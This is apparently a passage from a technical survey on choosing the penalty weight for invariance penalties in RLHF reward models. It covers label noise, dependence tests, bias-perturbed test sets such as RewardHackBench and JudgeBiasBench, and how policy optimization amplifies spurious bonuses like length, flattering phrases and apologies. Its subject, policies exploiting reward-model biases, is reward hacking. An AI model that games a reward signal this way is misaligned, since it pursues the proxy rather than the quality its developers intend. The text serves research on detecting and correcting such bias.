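Slicing by several attributes at once makes the groups even smaller, as Delzer and Bender also point out. With three attributes that each have an agreement rate of 0.8 and are otherwise unrelated, all three point to the rejected response in 0.8% of pairs. Computing balanced accuracy for one attribute at a time keeps the slices larger, but a penalty weight could then look good on length while the reward model relies more heavily on formatting. Every recorded attribute is therefore worth tracking for each candidate weight.

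### When the labels are wrong

The label determines both which slice a pair belongs to and whether the model ranked the pair correctly. An annotator who picks the worse response because it is longer turns a conflict pair into an agreement pair.

Suppose the attribute is unrelated to quality, so the true agreement rate is 0.5, but annotators follow the attribute on 30% of conflict pairs. The recorded agreement rate is then 0.65. Of the recorded agreement pairs, 77% are genuine and 23% are conflict pairs with the wrong label. With $\mu=1$, a reward model that uses only content agrees with the genuine labels 84.1% of the time and with the wrong ones 15.9% of the time, so its measured accuracy on agreement pairs is 68.4%. The recorded conflict pairs are all genuine, so its accuracy on them is 84.1%. Measured balanced accuracy is therefore 76.3%, although the true figure is 84.1%.

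The measured figure is too low, but the ranking of models survives. If $a$ is the genuine share of recorded agreement pairs, here 0.77, then

$$\text{measured balanced accuracy} = a \times \text{true balanced accuracy} + \frac{1-a}{2}.$$

The best model by the true measure is therefore also the best by the measured one, and $w=0$ is still the best choice. This result depends on the toy model's assumption that annotators follow the attribute equally often whether or not the content is clear. Real annotators are probably easier to sway when two responses are close.

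In an extreme version, annotators follow the attribute on exactly the 30% of conflict pairs whose content least favours the better response. The correctly labelled conflict pairs are then all easy, so giving the attribute a moderate weight does not reduce accuracy on them. Measured balanced accuracy peaks at 97.3% at $w=0.48$, compared with 88.5% at $w=0$, but true accuracy at $w=0.48$ is only 81.5%. Testing on held-out pairs from the same annotators would not reveal this lower true accuracy.

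Random label errors also distort the comparison between slices. If the true agreement rate is 0.8 and 10% of all pairs are mislabeled, mislabeled agreement pairs make up 31% of the much smaller conflict slice. A reward model that ignores the attribute then appears to do far worse on conflict pairs than on agreement pairs. The next table shows how each kind of error affects such a model and which attribute weight each criterion would select.

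| Labels on the held-out pairs | Agreement pairs, $w=0$ | Conflict pairs, $w=0$ | Best $w$ by balanced accuracy | Best $w$ by worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% wrong at random, true rate 0.8 | 82.3% | 63.1% | 0 | −0.38 |
| Attribute followed on a random 30% of conflict pairs, true rate 0.5 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Attribute followed on the hardest 30% of conflict pairs, true rate 0.5 | 76.9% | 100% | 0.48 | 0.56 |

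A gap between the slices is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on the attribute. Selecting by the worse slice is particularly risky because it favors models that close a gap caused by the labels. With random errors, it selects a model that penalizes responses for having the attribute. Balanced accuracy is more robust to these errors, so it seems the better choice for preference data, even though the classification literature mostly uses worst-group accuracy. Having careful annotators relabel a few hundred conflict and agreement pairs, with the attribute hidden where possible, would help with all three kinds of error.

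### Measuring dependence directly

A developer can also ignore accuracy and measure how strongly the held-out scores depend on the attribute. They can do this by computing the penalty on held-out pairs, but they can't just choose the weight with the lowest held-out MMD, because a reward model that scores everything the same has an MMD of zero. With a fixed kernel, shrinking all the scores towards a common value also generally lowers the MMD, even though it leaves every ranking unchanged. The developer therefore has to put the candidates' scores on a common scale before comparing them, for example by dividing each candidate's scores by their standard deviation.

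A permutation test can determine whether the statistic is large enough to reject independence. For the conditional form of independence, the developer takes the margin of each pair, which is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and computes the MMD between the margins of agreement pairs and those of conflict pairs. The developer then shuffles the agreement and conflict labels among the pairs, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence at the 5% level. The developer could then choose the smallest penalty weight at which the test no longer rejects independence.

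This rule treats failure to detect dependence as evidence of independence. With 100 pairs at an agreement rate of 0.8, even a simple test of the difference in mean margins would miss an attribute weight of 0.2 almost two times in three. A small validation set therefore favours a weak penalty, while a very large one can reject every candidate because of a dependence too slight to matter. The estimated size of the dependence, with its uncertainty, is more useful than whether the test rejects.

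### Combining risk and discrepancy

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, propose selecting models by a mixture of prediction error and dependence. Their score, which the chosen model should minimize on validation data, is

$$\beta(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{risk}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{discrepancy}},$$

where $L_{\text{risk}}$ is the classification loss and $L_{\text{discrepancy}}$ is the MMD between the model's internal features in different training domains. They set $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, and report similar performance for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3. To avoid extreme models, they consider only those between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss.

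They motivate the score with a theorem. With the final classifier fixed, $T(\Delta)$ is the smallest discrepancy between seen and unseen domains that any representation can achieve while keeping the risk on seen domains at or below $\Delta$. If the measure of discrepancy is convex, $T$ is convex and never increases as $\Delta$ grows. It never increases because a looser limit on risk allows every representation that the stricter limit allowed, and perhaps others with lower discrepancy. To prove convexity, they mix the best representations for two different limits, which strictly speaking requires randomized representations.

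Lyu and colleagues read this as showing that no model can minimize both quantities at once. The theorem doesn't establish that, because a function that never increases may be flat. In Wang and colleagues' concept-bias task, for example, a perfect classifier has no error and no dependence on the concept. The theorem also concerns the unseen domain, whereas the score has to be computed from the available domains.

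The experiments used 12 training algorithms and compared the new score with selection by validation accuracy. The Colored MNIST experiments tested only on the domain with reversed colours.

| Dataset | Algorithms that improved | Average accuracy, selected by validation accuracy | Average accuracy, selected by the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (objects in four visual styles) | 7 of 12 | 84.4% | 84.0% |
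| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 8 of 12 | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 9 of 12 | 10.2% | 11.4% |

The score looks better when we count improvements than when we average the results. On PACS, three algorithms lost between 2.6 and 4.4 points, which outweighed the seven gains. On Colored MNIST, the best result was 15.6%, while a classifier that followed shape would score 75%.

The choice of discrepancy may explain the failure on Colored MNIST. If the two classes are about equally common in each domain, so are the two colours. A feature that records only colour then has about the same distribution in every domain, so comparing domains can't detect it. The percentile filter may also have removed classifiers that relied on shape, because they have higher loss on the training domains. A reward-model developer would avoid the detection problem by comparing responses with different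 values of the attribute, as the invariance penalty does.

But then the score becomes circular. Suppose the risk is the preference loss and the discrepancy is the same MMD that the training penalty uses. Dividing the score by $1-\alpha$ gives

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\mathrm{MMD},$$

which is the training loss with $\lambda=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Apart from overfitting and imperfect optimization, the model trained with that weight will have the best score. Setting $\alpha=0.2$ thus amounts to choosing $\lambda=0.25$ before looking at any data, and the range from 0.1 to 0.3 corresponds to weights from 0.11 to 0.43. The combined score replaces one arbitrary number with another. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the best $\alpha$ may vary between datasets and leave the problem of setting it open.

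### Why zero dependence can be the wrong target

Even if dependence could be measured perfectly, one would still have to choose which dependence to measure. In the earlier two-feature model with $\mu=1$ and $\rho=0.8$, equalizing average scores without regard to the label forces $w=-0.6$ and lowers in-distribution accuracy to 71.3%. In general, the required weight is $-\mu(2\rho-1)$, so the more reliably the attribute accompanies better responses, the more heavily the model must penalize it.

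Comparing pairs with the same label avoids this, but it fails when the annotators cause the correlation. If the attribute is unrelated to quality and annotators follow it on a random 30% of conflict pairs, the mislabelled pairs lower the average content margin among recorded agreement pairs from 1 to 0.54, while the average among recorded conflict pairs stays at 1. To equalize the two averages, a reward model has to add a bonus for the attribute.

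| Origin of the correlation | $w$ that equalizes averages overall | $w$ that equalizes averages given the label |
|---|---|---|
| Better responses have the attribute more often, with correct labels | −0.6 | 0 |
| Annotators follow the attribute, which is unrelated to quality | 0 | 0.23 |

The second mistake loses much less accuracy. True accuracy is 83.5% at $w=0.23$, against 84.1% for content alone. Real preference data probably mix the two origins, in which case neither statistic should be exactly zero.

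Veitch and colleagues note that the two conditions, known in fairness research as demographic parity and equalized odds, are generally incompatible, so a developer can't simply require both. Suppose the scores don't depend on $Z$ once the label is known. The scores for $Z=+1$ pairs and for $Z=-1$ pairs are then mixtures of the same two distributions, one for each label, but in different proportions. The mixtures can be the same only if the two distributions are identical, in which case the scores carry no information about which response is better.

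Accuracy on the slices can reveal an overcorrection that would improve a dependence statistic. At $w=-0.6$, accuracy is 65.5% on agreement pairs and 94.5% on conflict pairs, so balanced accuracy is 80.0%, about four points below its maximum. If balanced accuracy starts to fall while the measured dependence is still shrinking, the developer may be using the wrong form of independence or too large a penalty weight.

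Even when the developer has chosen the right form, low dependence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, because opposite biases can cancel, such as a bonus for length on coding questions and a deduction for it on factual ones. Computing the statistic separately for each type of prompt would reveal that cancellation, but not one within a type. Veitch and colleagues also mention attribute values that never occur in the training data. A reward model could show no length bias up to 500 words, the range containing all the held-out responses, and still give a large bonus to a policy's 2,000-word response.

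## Test sets with deliberately added bias

The checks in the previous section use unedited responses. A developer can also edit responses to change the spurious attribute without changing their quality, then compare the scores before and after. This comes closer to testing counterfactual invariance, and it can reveal biases that dependence statistics miss because they cancel out or occur at lengths the unedited responses don't cover.

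To build a bias-perturbed test set, the developer starts with held-out pairs whose ordering is fairly certain, adds the attribute to one response or removes it from the other, and checks that the better response is still better. The edited pair keeps its original label, so the developer doesn't need new preference judgements. But if an edit reverses the true ordering, the test will count a correct ranking as a mistake.

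### Accuracy, flips and score shifts

The simplest measure is the change in accuracy between the original and edited pairs. The flip rate is the share of correct rankings that become wrong after the edit. The score shift is the change in the better response's score lead over the worse one, and it shows effects too small to change a ranking.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these for JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 kinds of bias. Nine of the 12 apply to reward models. The others, such as a preference for whichever response comes first, arise only when a judge sees both responses together. The table shows results for two reward models on 3,004 pairs.

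| Measure | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original pairs | 83.0% | 80.3% |
| Correct rankings that became wrong | 288 | 270 |
| Wrong rankings that became correct | 243 | 200 |
| Flip rate | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.5 points | −2.3 points |
| Average lead of the better response | 9.15, then 8.54 | 4.36, then 4.01 |

The two models have the same flip rate, but their accuracy fell by much less than one might expect from that rate, because many wrong rankings became correct. Zhou and colleagues designed the edits to favour the worse response, so these corrections probably come from something else that the edits changed. Some of the new mistakes probably do too. For the Llama-based model, chance could plausibly explain the difference between 288 new mistakes and 243 corrections (their test gives p = 0.056). Reporting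 a flip rate without the count of flips in the other direction can therefore make a model look more biased than it is.

Flip rates still show differences between models that ordinary accuracy does not. Another reward model in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, was correct on 83.1% of the original pairs, nearly the same share as the Llama-based Skywork model, but its flip rate was 23.3%.

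Opposite biases can cancel in an average score shift. For example, the earlier reward model favours long responses on half of all prompts and short ones on the other half, so lengthening short responses changes every score, but the average change is zero. Averaging the absolute changes would reveal the bias. That average also includes accidental effects of the edit, so the developer needs a baseline from edits that don't change the attribute. As with the dependence statistics, the developer also needs to put the candidates' scores on a common scale before comparing their shifts.

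### Inserted phrases

A fixed phrase is the easiest attribute to add because the rest of the response stays unchanged. Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." into 20%, 40% or 80% of the training pairs from HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences. In these pairs, the phrase appeared in the chosen response with a probability of 30%, 50% or 70%, and otherwise in the rejected response. At test time, they added the phrase to rejected responses. The table gives their results when 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase.

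| Probability of the phrase in the chosen response in training | Reward model | Accuracy on natural pairs | Accuracy with the phrase in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Ordinary | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| 70% | Penalized | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| 50% | Ordinary | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 50% | Penalized | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| 30% | Ordinary | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 30% | Penalized | 88.0% | 92.2% |

In the first setting, the penalty worked well. With the phrase added, the ordinary model lost 6.7 points, the penalized model lost only one, and InfoRM, the general compression method mentioned earlier, lost 2.4.

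The last setting shows a weakness of the test. In training, the phrase mostly accompanied rejected responses, and the ordinary model learned to score responses with it lower. That model depends on the phrase as much as before, but adding the supposedly adversarial phrase raises its accuracy by 8.4 points. The penalized model also gained 4.1 points when the phrase was uninformative in training, where an invariant model would have gained nothing.

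A test that puts the attribute only in the rejected response gives higher accuracy to models that penalize the attribute. In the two-feature model with $\mu=1$, suppose the original pairs don't differ in the attribute, and adding it to the rejected response lowers the score difference by $w$. Accuracy is then $\Phi(1-w)$, which is 62.1% at $w=0.69$, 84.1% at $w=0$ and 94.5% at $w=-0.6$. A developer who chose the penalty weight to maximize this accuracy would go well past invariance ($w=0$) and get a model that penalizes the attribute.

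The remedy is to make two copies of each pair, one with the attribute in the rejected response and one with it in the chosen response. Average accuracy over both copies is again balanced accuracy, which is highest at $w=0$, but the developer can now make as many conflict pairs as they want.

Small differences in the table may also be unrelated to the phrase, because the natural and adversarial sets seem to contain different pairs, which could differ in difficulty by a point or two. Li and colleagues describe the sets as two versions of the same clean data, but most of the overall accuracies they report match a weighted average of the natural and adversarial accuracies, with the adversarial accuracy weighted by the share of training pairs affected.

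Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses in Anthropic's dialogue data. In the test set, they added it to chosen and rejected responses alike with a probability of 0.3. They call this a test of sycophancy, although the phrase doesn't express agreement with anything the user believes.

| Reward model | Change in distribution | Change on other datasets |
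|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −11.4 points | −5.8 points |
| InfoRM | −4.0 points | −2.5 points |
| Factored | −1.7 points | −1.1 points |

These changes compare a model trained and tested on perturbed data with one trained and tested on clean data, so they combine the phrase's effect at test time with its effect on training. If the phrase was inserted independently in each test response, exactly one response has it in 42% of pairs, and half the time it is the wrong one. An ordinary model that always preferred the phrase, and otherwise kept its clean accuracy of 70.6%, would score 61.9%, a loss of 8.7 points. The actual loss was 11.4. If instead each pair received the phrase in both responses or in neither, a fixed bonus for the phrase would cancel out and cause no loss. Either way, part of the loss probably came from training, where the phrase predicted many of the labels and the model could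 learn less about content from them. Testing the same trained model on clean pairs would separate the two effects.

### Rewriting by a language model

Changing a response's length or confidence takes more than pasting in a phrase, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite the responses. Zhou and colleagues started with 500 pairs from HelpSteer3 for each kind of bias. For seven of the biases, including length, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to weaken the attribute in the better response and strengthen it in the worse one, and instructed it to change as little else as possible. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and discarded those where it disagreed with the original human preference. This left 291 pairs for length.

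Gemini probably disagreed with the human raters about many of the discarded pairs from the start, so most may not be failed rewrites. In the test for racial bias, Zhou and colleagues put a statement of identity in front of the better response without rewriting it, and the filter still removed 203 of 500 pairs, compared with 209 in the test for length bias. On the unfiltered sets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the human label only 74% to 80% of the time.

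The filter also removes pairs in which the added bias misled Gemini, so if reward models share Gemini's biases, the remaining pairs will understate them. Few pairs remain for each bias, which makes the flip rates imprecise. The lowest flip rate for length among the reward models was 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 17%. The flip rates at neighbouring penalty weights could easily differ by less than the width of that interval.

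A more basic problem is that rewriting changes more than the attribute. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its spelling, and a reward model may score the answer higher for that. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rewriting the response twice and comparing the first rewrite with the second, which restores the attribute's original value. The language model has then rewritten both responses in the comparison.

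Suppose length adds 0.5 to a response's score and incidental improvements from rewriting add 0.3. Comparing a short response with its lengthened version gives a difference of 0.8. Starting with a long response and shortening it gives a difference of 0.2, because the short version now has the improvements. With a double rewrite, the developer lengthens the short response and then shortens the result. Both rewritten versions contain the improvements, so the difference between them is 0.5. Starting with a long response gives the same difference.

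The correction relies on both versions having the same side effects. If the second rewrite polished the text further and added another 0.3, the estimate for the short response would fall to 0.2. The restored text may also lack something that the first rewrite removed. Still, a response and its double rewrite have the same value of the attribute, so the difference between their scores is a useful measure of how much the rewriting itself affects the score.

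Another safeguard is to test both adding and removing a behaviour. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe what a reward model seems to favour, then tested each description by rewriting responses. For the reward model FsfairX, adding the behaviour proposed by their best version raised the score in 65.3% of cases, and removing it lowered the score in 58.6%. Both happened in only 48.4%. A test that only added the behaviour would therefore have confirmed many effects that removing it did not.

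RM-Bench avoids some of these difficulties by varying style independently of quality. The incorrect answer has the more elaborate style on hard items, the correct answer does on easy items, and the styles match on normal items. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on hard and easy items, so the gap between them measures dependence on style, whether the model favors elaborate or plain answers.

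In Li and colleagues' results for length, RM-Bench accuracy was 41 points higher on easy items than on hard ones at a penalty weight of 1, and still 10 points higher at a weight of 10. By this measure, even the stronger penalty had not overcorrected for style. The penalty may be unable to remove some of the remaining gap, because it targeted length and style in RM-Bench also includes formatting.

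### Tasks with checkable answers

When a task has a correct answer, restyling the responses doesn't change which one is better, and the label doesn't depend on what annotators like. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses such tasks to test language models that act as judges. It takes correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and MR-GSM8K, a set of mathematical problems, with 500 examples for each bias. Llama 3.3 70B then makes the incorrect answers look better. For authority bias, it adds invented citations to the incorrect answers only. The same pairs would also work for testing a reward model.

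These pairs again put the attribute only in the worse response, so a reward model that disliked citations would score well on them. Because the labels are reliable, this is easy to fix by adding citations to the correct answers in a second copy of the pairs. It is harder to know whether the results carry over to requests for advice or creative writing, which have no answer key and where length and tone may matter more to raters.

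A low score on such a test can also mean that the model cannot distinguish the correct answer from the incorrect one even without the added bias. Zhou and colleagues call this a judgement error, and they use judgement bias for cases where an irrelevant attribute influences the model's judgement. Their flip rate counts only pairs that the model ranked correctly before the edit, which largely excludes judgement errors.

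RewardHackBench combines the two. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) assembled the benchmark's 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good responses. GPT-5-mini then introduced one specific failing into each good response, such as unsupported authority or missing caveats, while keeping the length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The hacked responses are on average 1% longer than the good ones. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of instruction following.

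Across eight reward models, accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but some failings misled particular models far more often. When GPT-5-mini had removed appropriate caveats, one model with 3 billion parameters preferred the good response only 21.4% of the time. Because the hacked responses are worse, this result doesn't show whether the model rewarded the confident tone or failed to detect the missing caveats. An invariance penalty could help only with the first problem. The pairs match in length, so a penalty on length has little to correct here.

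Liu and colleagues also used these pairs to set the strength of a correction, which is the same problem as setting a penalty weight. HARVE edits the final layer of a trained reward model, where a weight vector $w_r$ turns the internal representation into a score. It first takes pairs in which the model prefers the hacked response and finds the directions in the representation that separate the hacked responses from the good ones. With $P$ as the projection onto those directions, it replaces $w_r$ by

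$$w_r - \alpha P w_r.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the score no longer responds to these directions, and above 1 it responds in the opposite way. Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for each model by its accuracy on the failings they targeted, while also monitoring its performance on RM-Bench. The chosen values run from 1.1 to 2.5, so all of them reverse the original tendency, as one would expect when the attribute always appears in the worse response. Reversal may be right for missing caveats, which are a real fault, but the same procedure applied to length would tend to produce a reward model that penalizes long answers.

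### Sensitivity to real quality

The developer also has to check that the scores respond to real differences in quality, because a reward model that gives every response the same score passes any test that only checks whether scores change.

Li and colleagues' format experiment shows how much an invariance test can miss. They added a small number of biased pairs to about 71,600 preference pairs. In each added pair, both responses had the same content, but the one labeled as better used bold type or a list. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data and the list pairs 1.4%. They then measured how often each reward model preferred the formatted version, with 50% as the ideal. The last column of the table averages accuracy over the four parts of a filtered RewardBench.

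| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers list | Average RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary, without the biased pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| Format Decoupling, an earlier method | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |
| Penalized | 51.2% | 52.0% | 88.7% |

The last three models have win rates almost equally close to 50%, but their accuracy differs by up to ten points. Random scores or opposite biases that cancel would also produce a win rate of 50%, so the first and last columns are informative only when read together.

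Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, provide an even clearer case. Their method uses a score for how well one can reconstruct the prompt from the response. They took the preferred responses from 300 pairs and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in another style while keeping the facts. The score favoured the original over the rewrite in up to 87.7% of cases. But it did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. (An invariant reward model would have no reason to prefer either the original or the rewrite, so a high figure on this test is not a sign of invariance either.)

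One way to test a reward model's sensitivity to quality is to damage a response on purpose. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique to create training data for a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse, and the better version is labeled as preferred. Held-out pairs of this kind would show whether a stronger penalty has made the reward model less responsive to factual errors as well as to length.

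Crome's other training pairs suggest an easy test of invariance that doesn't require rewriting responses. Srivastava and colleagues attach two responses to an unrelated question and train the reward model to treat them as a tie, since neither answers it. A developer could score held-out responses in the same way. If the longer response usually scores higher even when both are irrelevant, the reward model probably rewards length itself. The test assumes that two irrelevant answers deserve the same score, which seems less certain if one of them is incoherent.

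### Attributes left out of tuning

The phrase experiments use the same words in training and testing. A penalty defined by the presence of "Yes, you are right." could remove the reward for that phrase but not for "You are absolutely correct", and the test would not reveal this. The developer should at least test other wordings, preferably including some that a different person or language model wrote.

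The same concern applies to whole kinds of bias, and holding one out is a partial check. If the developer has test sets for length, flattery, formatting and unsupported authority, they can use the first three to choose the penalty weight and leave the fourth unused until the choice is final. The fourth set can then show whether the chosen weight has made the reward model more biased toward unsupported authority, though a penalty on length should not be expected to remove that bias.

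Liu and colleagues' experiments come close to this. For each reward model, they corrected the three or four failings on which it did worst among the professional pairs, and measured accuracy on the others separately. Averaging their results by model gives an accuracy gain of 24 points on the targeted failings and one point on the rest, though they report 21.1 points for the targeted failings in their summary. They also say accuracy on the other failings improved for all eight models, but their detailed results show a decline for three.

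Results were mixed on the kinds of failure used only for testing. On average, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on pairs where the hacked response answers a different question, but fell by 1.1 points on pairs where polished writing hides a mistake. Three models lost between 2.6 and 4.7 points on the second kind of pair. RM-Bench is less useful as an independent check because it had already influenced the strength of the correction.

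A correction for length may do little for other biases. Liu and colleagues estimated a style direction from the difference between long and short responses, and removed only that direction from the reward model. On average, accuracy on the targeted failings fell by 0.8 points, compared with a rise of 16.7 points when they removed the directions for those failings. The two kinds of direction overlap somewhat, so it makes sense to hold out a whole family of related biases. Holding out bold type while tuning on lists, for example, would be a much easier test.

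Penalties can also interfere with each other. Li and colleagues trained one model with a flattery penalty and another with both flattery and length penalties, each at a weight of 1. When 40% of the training pairs were affected, adding the length penalty lowered accuracy on the adversarial flattery test from 88.6% to 84.4%, close to the ordinary model's 82.6%. Adding a flattery penalty to a length penalty raised the correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.44. A weight that works for one attribute alone may need adjusting when a second penalty is added.

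Existing benchmarks are a fairer test of methods that do not name the attributes in advance. Wu and colleagues (2025) built reWordBench to check whether reward models stay consistent when their inputs are reworded without changing the meaning. Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome was more robust on this benchmark than the methods they compared it with, although Crome's training edits concern only the qualities that matter.

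He et al. found six biases in one reward model, including padding and overconfident wording. They then fine-tuned three reward models on preference pairs whose rejected responses showed these biases. As an important comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

| Reward model | Test set | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
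| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. Without that comparison, readers could easily have credited the whole gain to debiasing. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted data made a larger difference for the first two models, perhaps because that benchmark more closely matches the six biases.

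He and colleagues also checked general ability on JudgeBench. *BiasScope* (2026) describes this benchmark as 620 pairs, each with one correct and one subtly incorrect answer. Targeted training raised accuracy by 1.7 points for FsfairX and lowered it by 1.3 for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork. With 620 pairs, the standard error of a single accuracy is about two points, so the test could miss a modest loss of judgement.

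## Checking the weight by optimizing a policy against the reward model

The tests so far use responses collected or edited in advance, but in RLHF each update changes the policy's response distribution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats the resulting distribution shift as a central concern. A developer can reproduce this shift on a small scale by optimizing a policy against the reward model trained with each candidate penalty weight, then measure how much more common the spurious attribute becomes in the policy's responses.

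This check can also expose an attribute that nobody thought to record. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of overoptimization to a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

### How optimization magnifies a small bonus

Reinforcement learning in RLHF usually maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that maximizes this objective is

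$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a phrase adds $b$ to the score of any response, and the starting policy uses it independently of what else it writes. Full optimization then multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{b/\beta}$. On the artificial data with an agreement rate of 0.8, the ordinary bonus was about 1.39. A penalty that removed 93% of it would leave a bonus of 0.1. In the two-feature model with $\mu=1$, the remaining bonus lowers accuracy on conflict pairs by 1.2 points, a drop that a developer could easily miss.

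The table shows how a bonus of 0.1 affects a phrase that the starting policy uses in 10% of responses. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Optimization | Responses with the phrase |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Best-of-16 | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta=0.1$ | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta=0.05$ | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\beta=0.01$ | Over 99.9% |

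The best-of-16 figure assumes scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2, as in the two-feature model. The reinforcement-learning figures describe a fully optimized policy, and a short run will stop before that point. Even so, the same reward model could look harmless or badly biased depending on $\beta$.

Wang and colleagues used an initial $\beta$ of 0.01 in their flattering-phrase experiment. At that setting, a reward bonus of 0.03 for the phrase is enough to raise its frequency from 80% of responses to 99%. This may be why some of their policies still used the phrase heavily after training with the conditional penalty.

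A policy can exploit length further than it can exploit a phrase, because it can still raise its reward by writing more after it has found most of the ways to improve its content. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes early scaling experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented the general pattern. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters and labelled the data for smaller proxy models. Optimizing a policy against a proxy kept raising the proxy's score, while the gold score rose at first and then often fell. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem.

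### Running the check

The developer trains a reward model at each candidate weight, including zero, and samples perhaps 50 responses to each of several hundred new prompts. Every reward model scores the same responses. The developer then records the attribute and an independent judgement of quality for the responses each model would select.

A single set of $N$ samples gives the results for every smaller $n$ as well. If the responses are ranked from lowest score to highest, the one at rank $i$ is the best of a random subset of size $n$ with probability

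$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

Averaging length with these probabilities as weights gives the expected length under best-of-$n$, so the developer can plot length and quality against $n$ without sampling again. For a reinforcement-learning run, the developer can plot the equivalent curves from saved checkpoints, with KL divergence on the horizontal axis.

Comparing reward models at the same $\beta$ can be misleading because the invariance penalty may shrink the scores. Halving every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$. The policy moves less and the attribute spreads less, even though the reward model ranks responses as before. The developer can avoid this by standardizing the scores before training the policy or by comparing checkpoints with equal KL divergence. Best-of-$n$ avoids the problem because it depends only on the ranking.

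A policy's reward during training doesn't measure its quality. Li and colleagues treat the higher rewards in their training runs as evidence for their method, but those rewards come from different reward models, whose scales may differ.

Shorter responses aren't necessarily better. With the fixed deduction for length that Li and colleagues used as a comparison, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 76.0%, compared with 83.9% for the baseline. A developer who measured only length could have mistaken this for successful debiasing.

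### Length and win rate across 60 runs

For each run in their length experiment, Wang and colleagues plotted the length of the policy's responses and its win rate against the starting policy. At a given length, the best penalized runs tended to win more often than runs that used the ordinary reward model with a length deduction.

The printed formula for the win-rate score is 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons. Without ties, a policy that wins 55% of comparisons therefore scores 60, and this advantage in score is twice the difference in win rates.

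A run is also more likely to be on the frontier if its measured score is too high by chance. Suppose 15 runs are equally good and produce responses of similar length, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest measured score will exceed the true value by about 3.5 points on average. A developer who copies the settings of a run on the frontier should therefore expect a somewhat lower win rate than the one measured for that run.

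The frontier doesn't determine which penalty weight to use. Its points differ in the number of length bins and in $\beta$ as well as in $\lambda$, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the weight. Even if it did, a developer would still have to decide how much win rate to give up for shorter answers.

The ranking of 50 responses per prompt, described earlier, comes closer to isolating the weight's effect because it involves no policy training. The top-ranked response is the one that best-of-50 would return, so its average length at each weight measures the drift. But Wang and colleagues did not report the quality of the top-ranked responses, so one can't tell whether a higher weight removed padding or useful detail.

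### Policies trained with the mutual-information penalty

Li and colleagues used reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. Their penalty lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.533 to 0.468. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the policy trained with the penalized reward model averaged 679 tokens per response on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts, compared with 754 for the baseline and 722 for ALBM, an earlier method that penalizes the linear correlation between score and length. A language-model judge preferred this policy to the baseline in 54.3% of comparisons.

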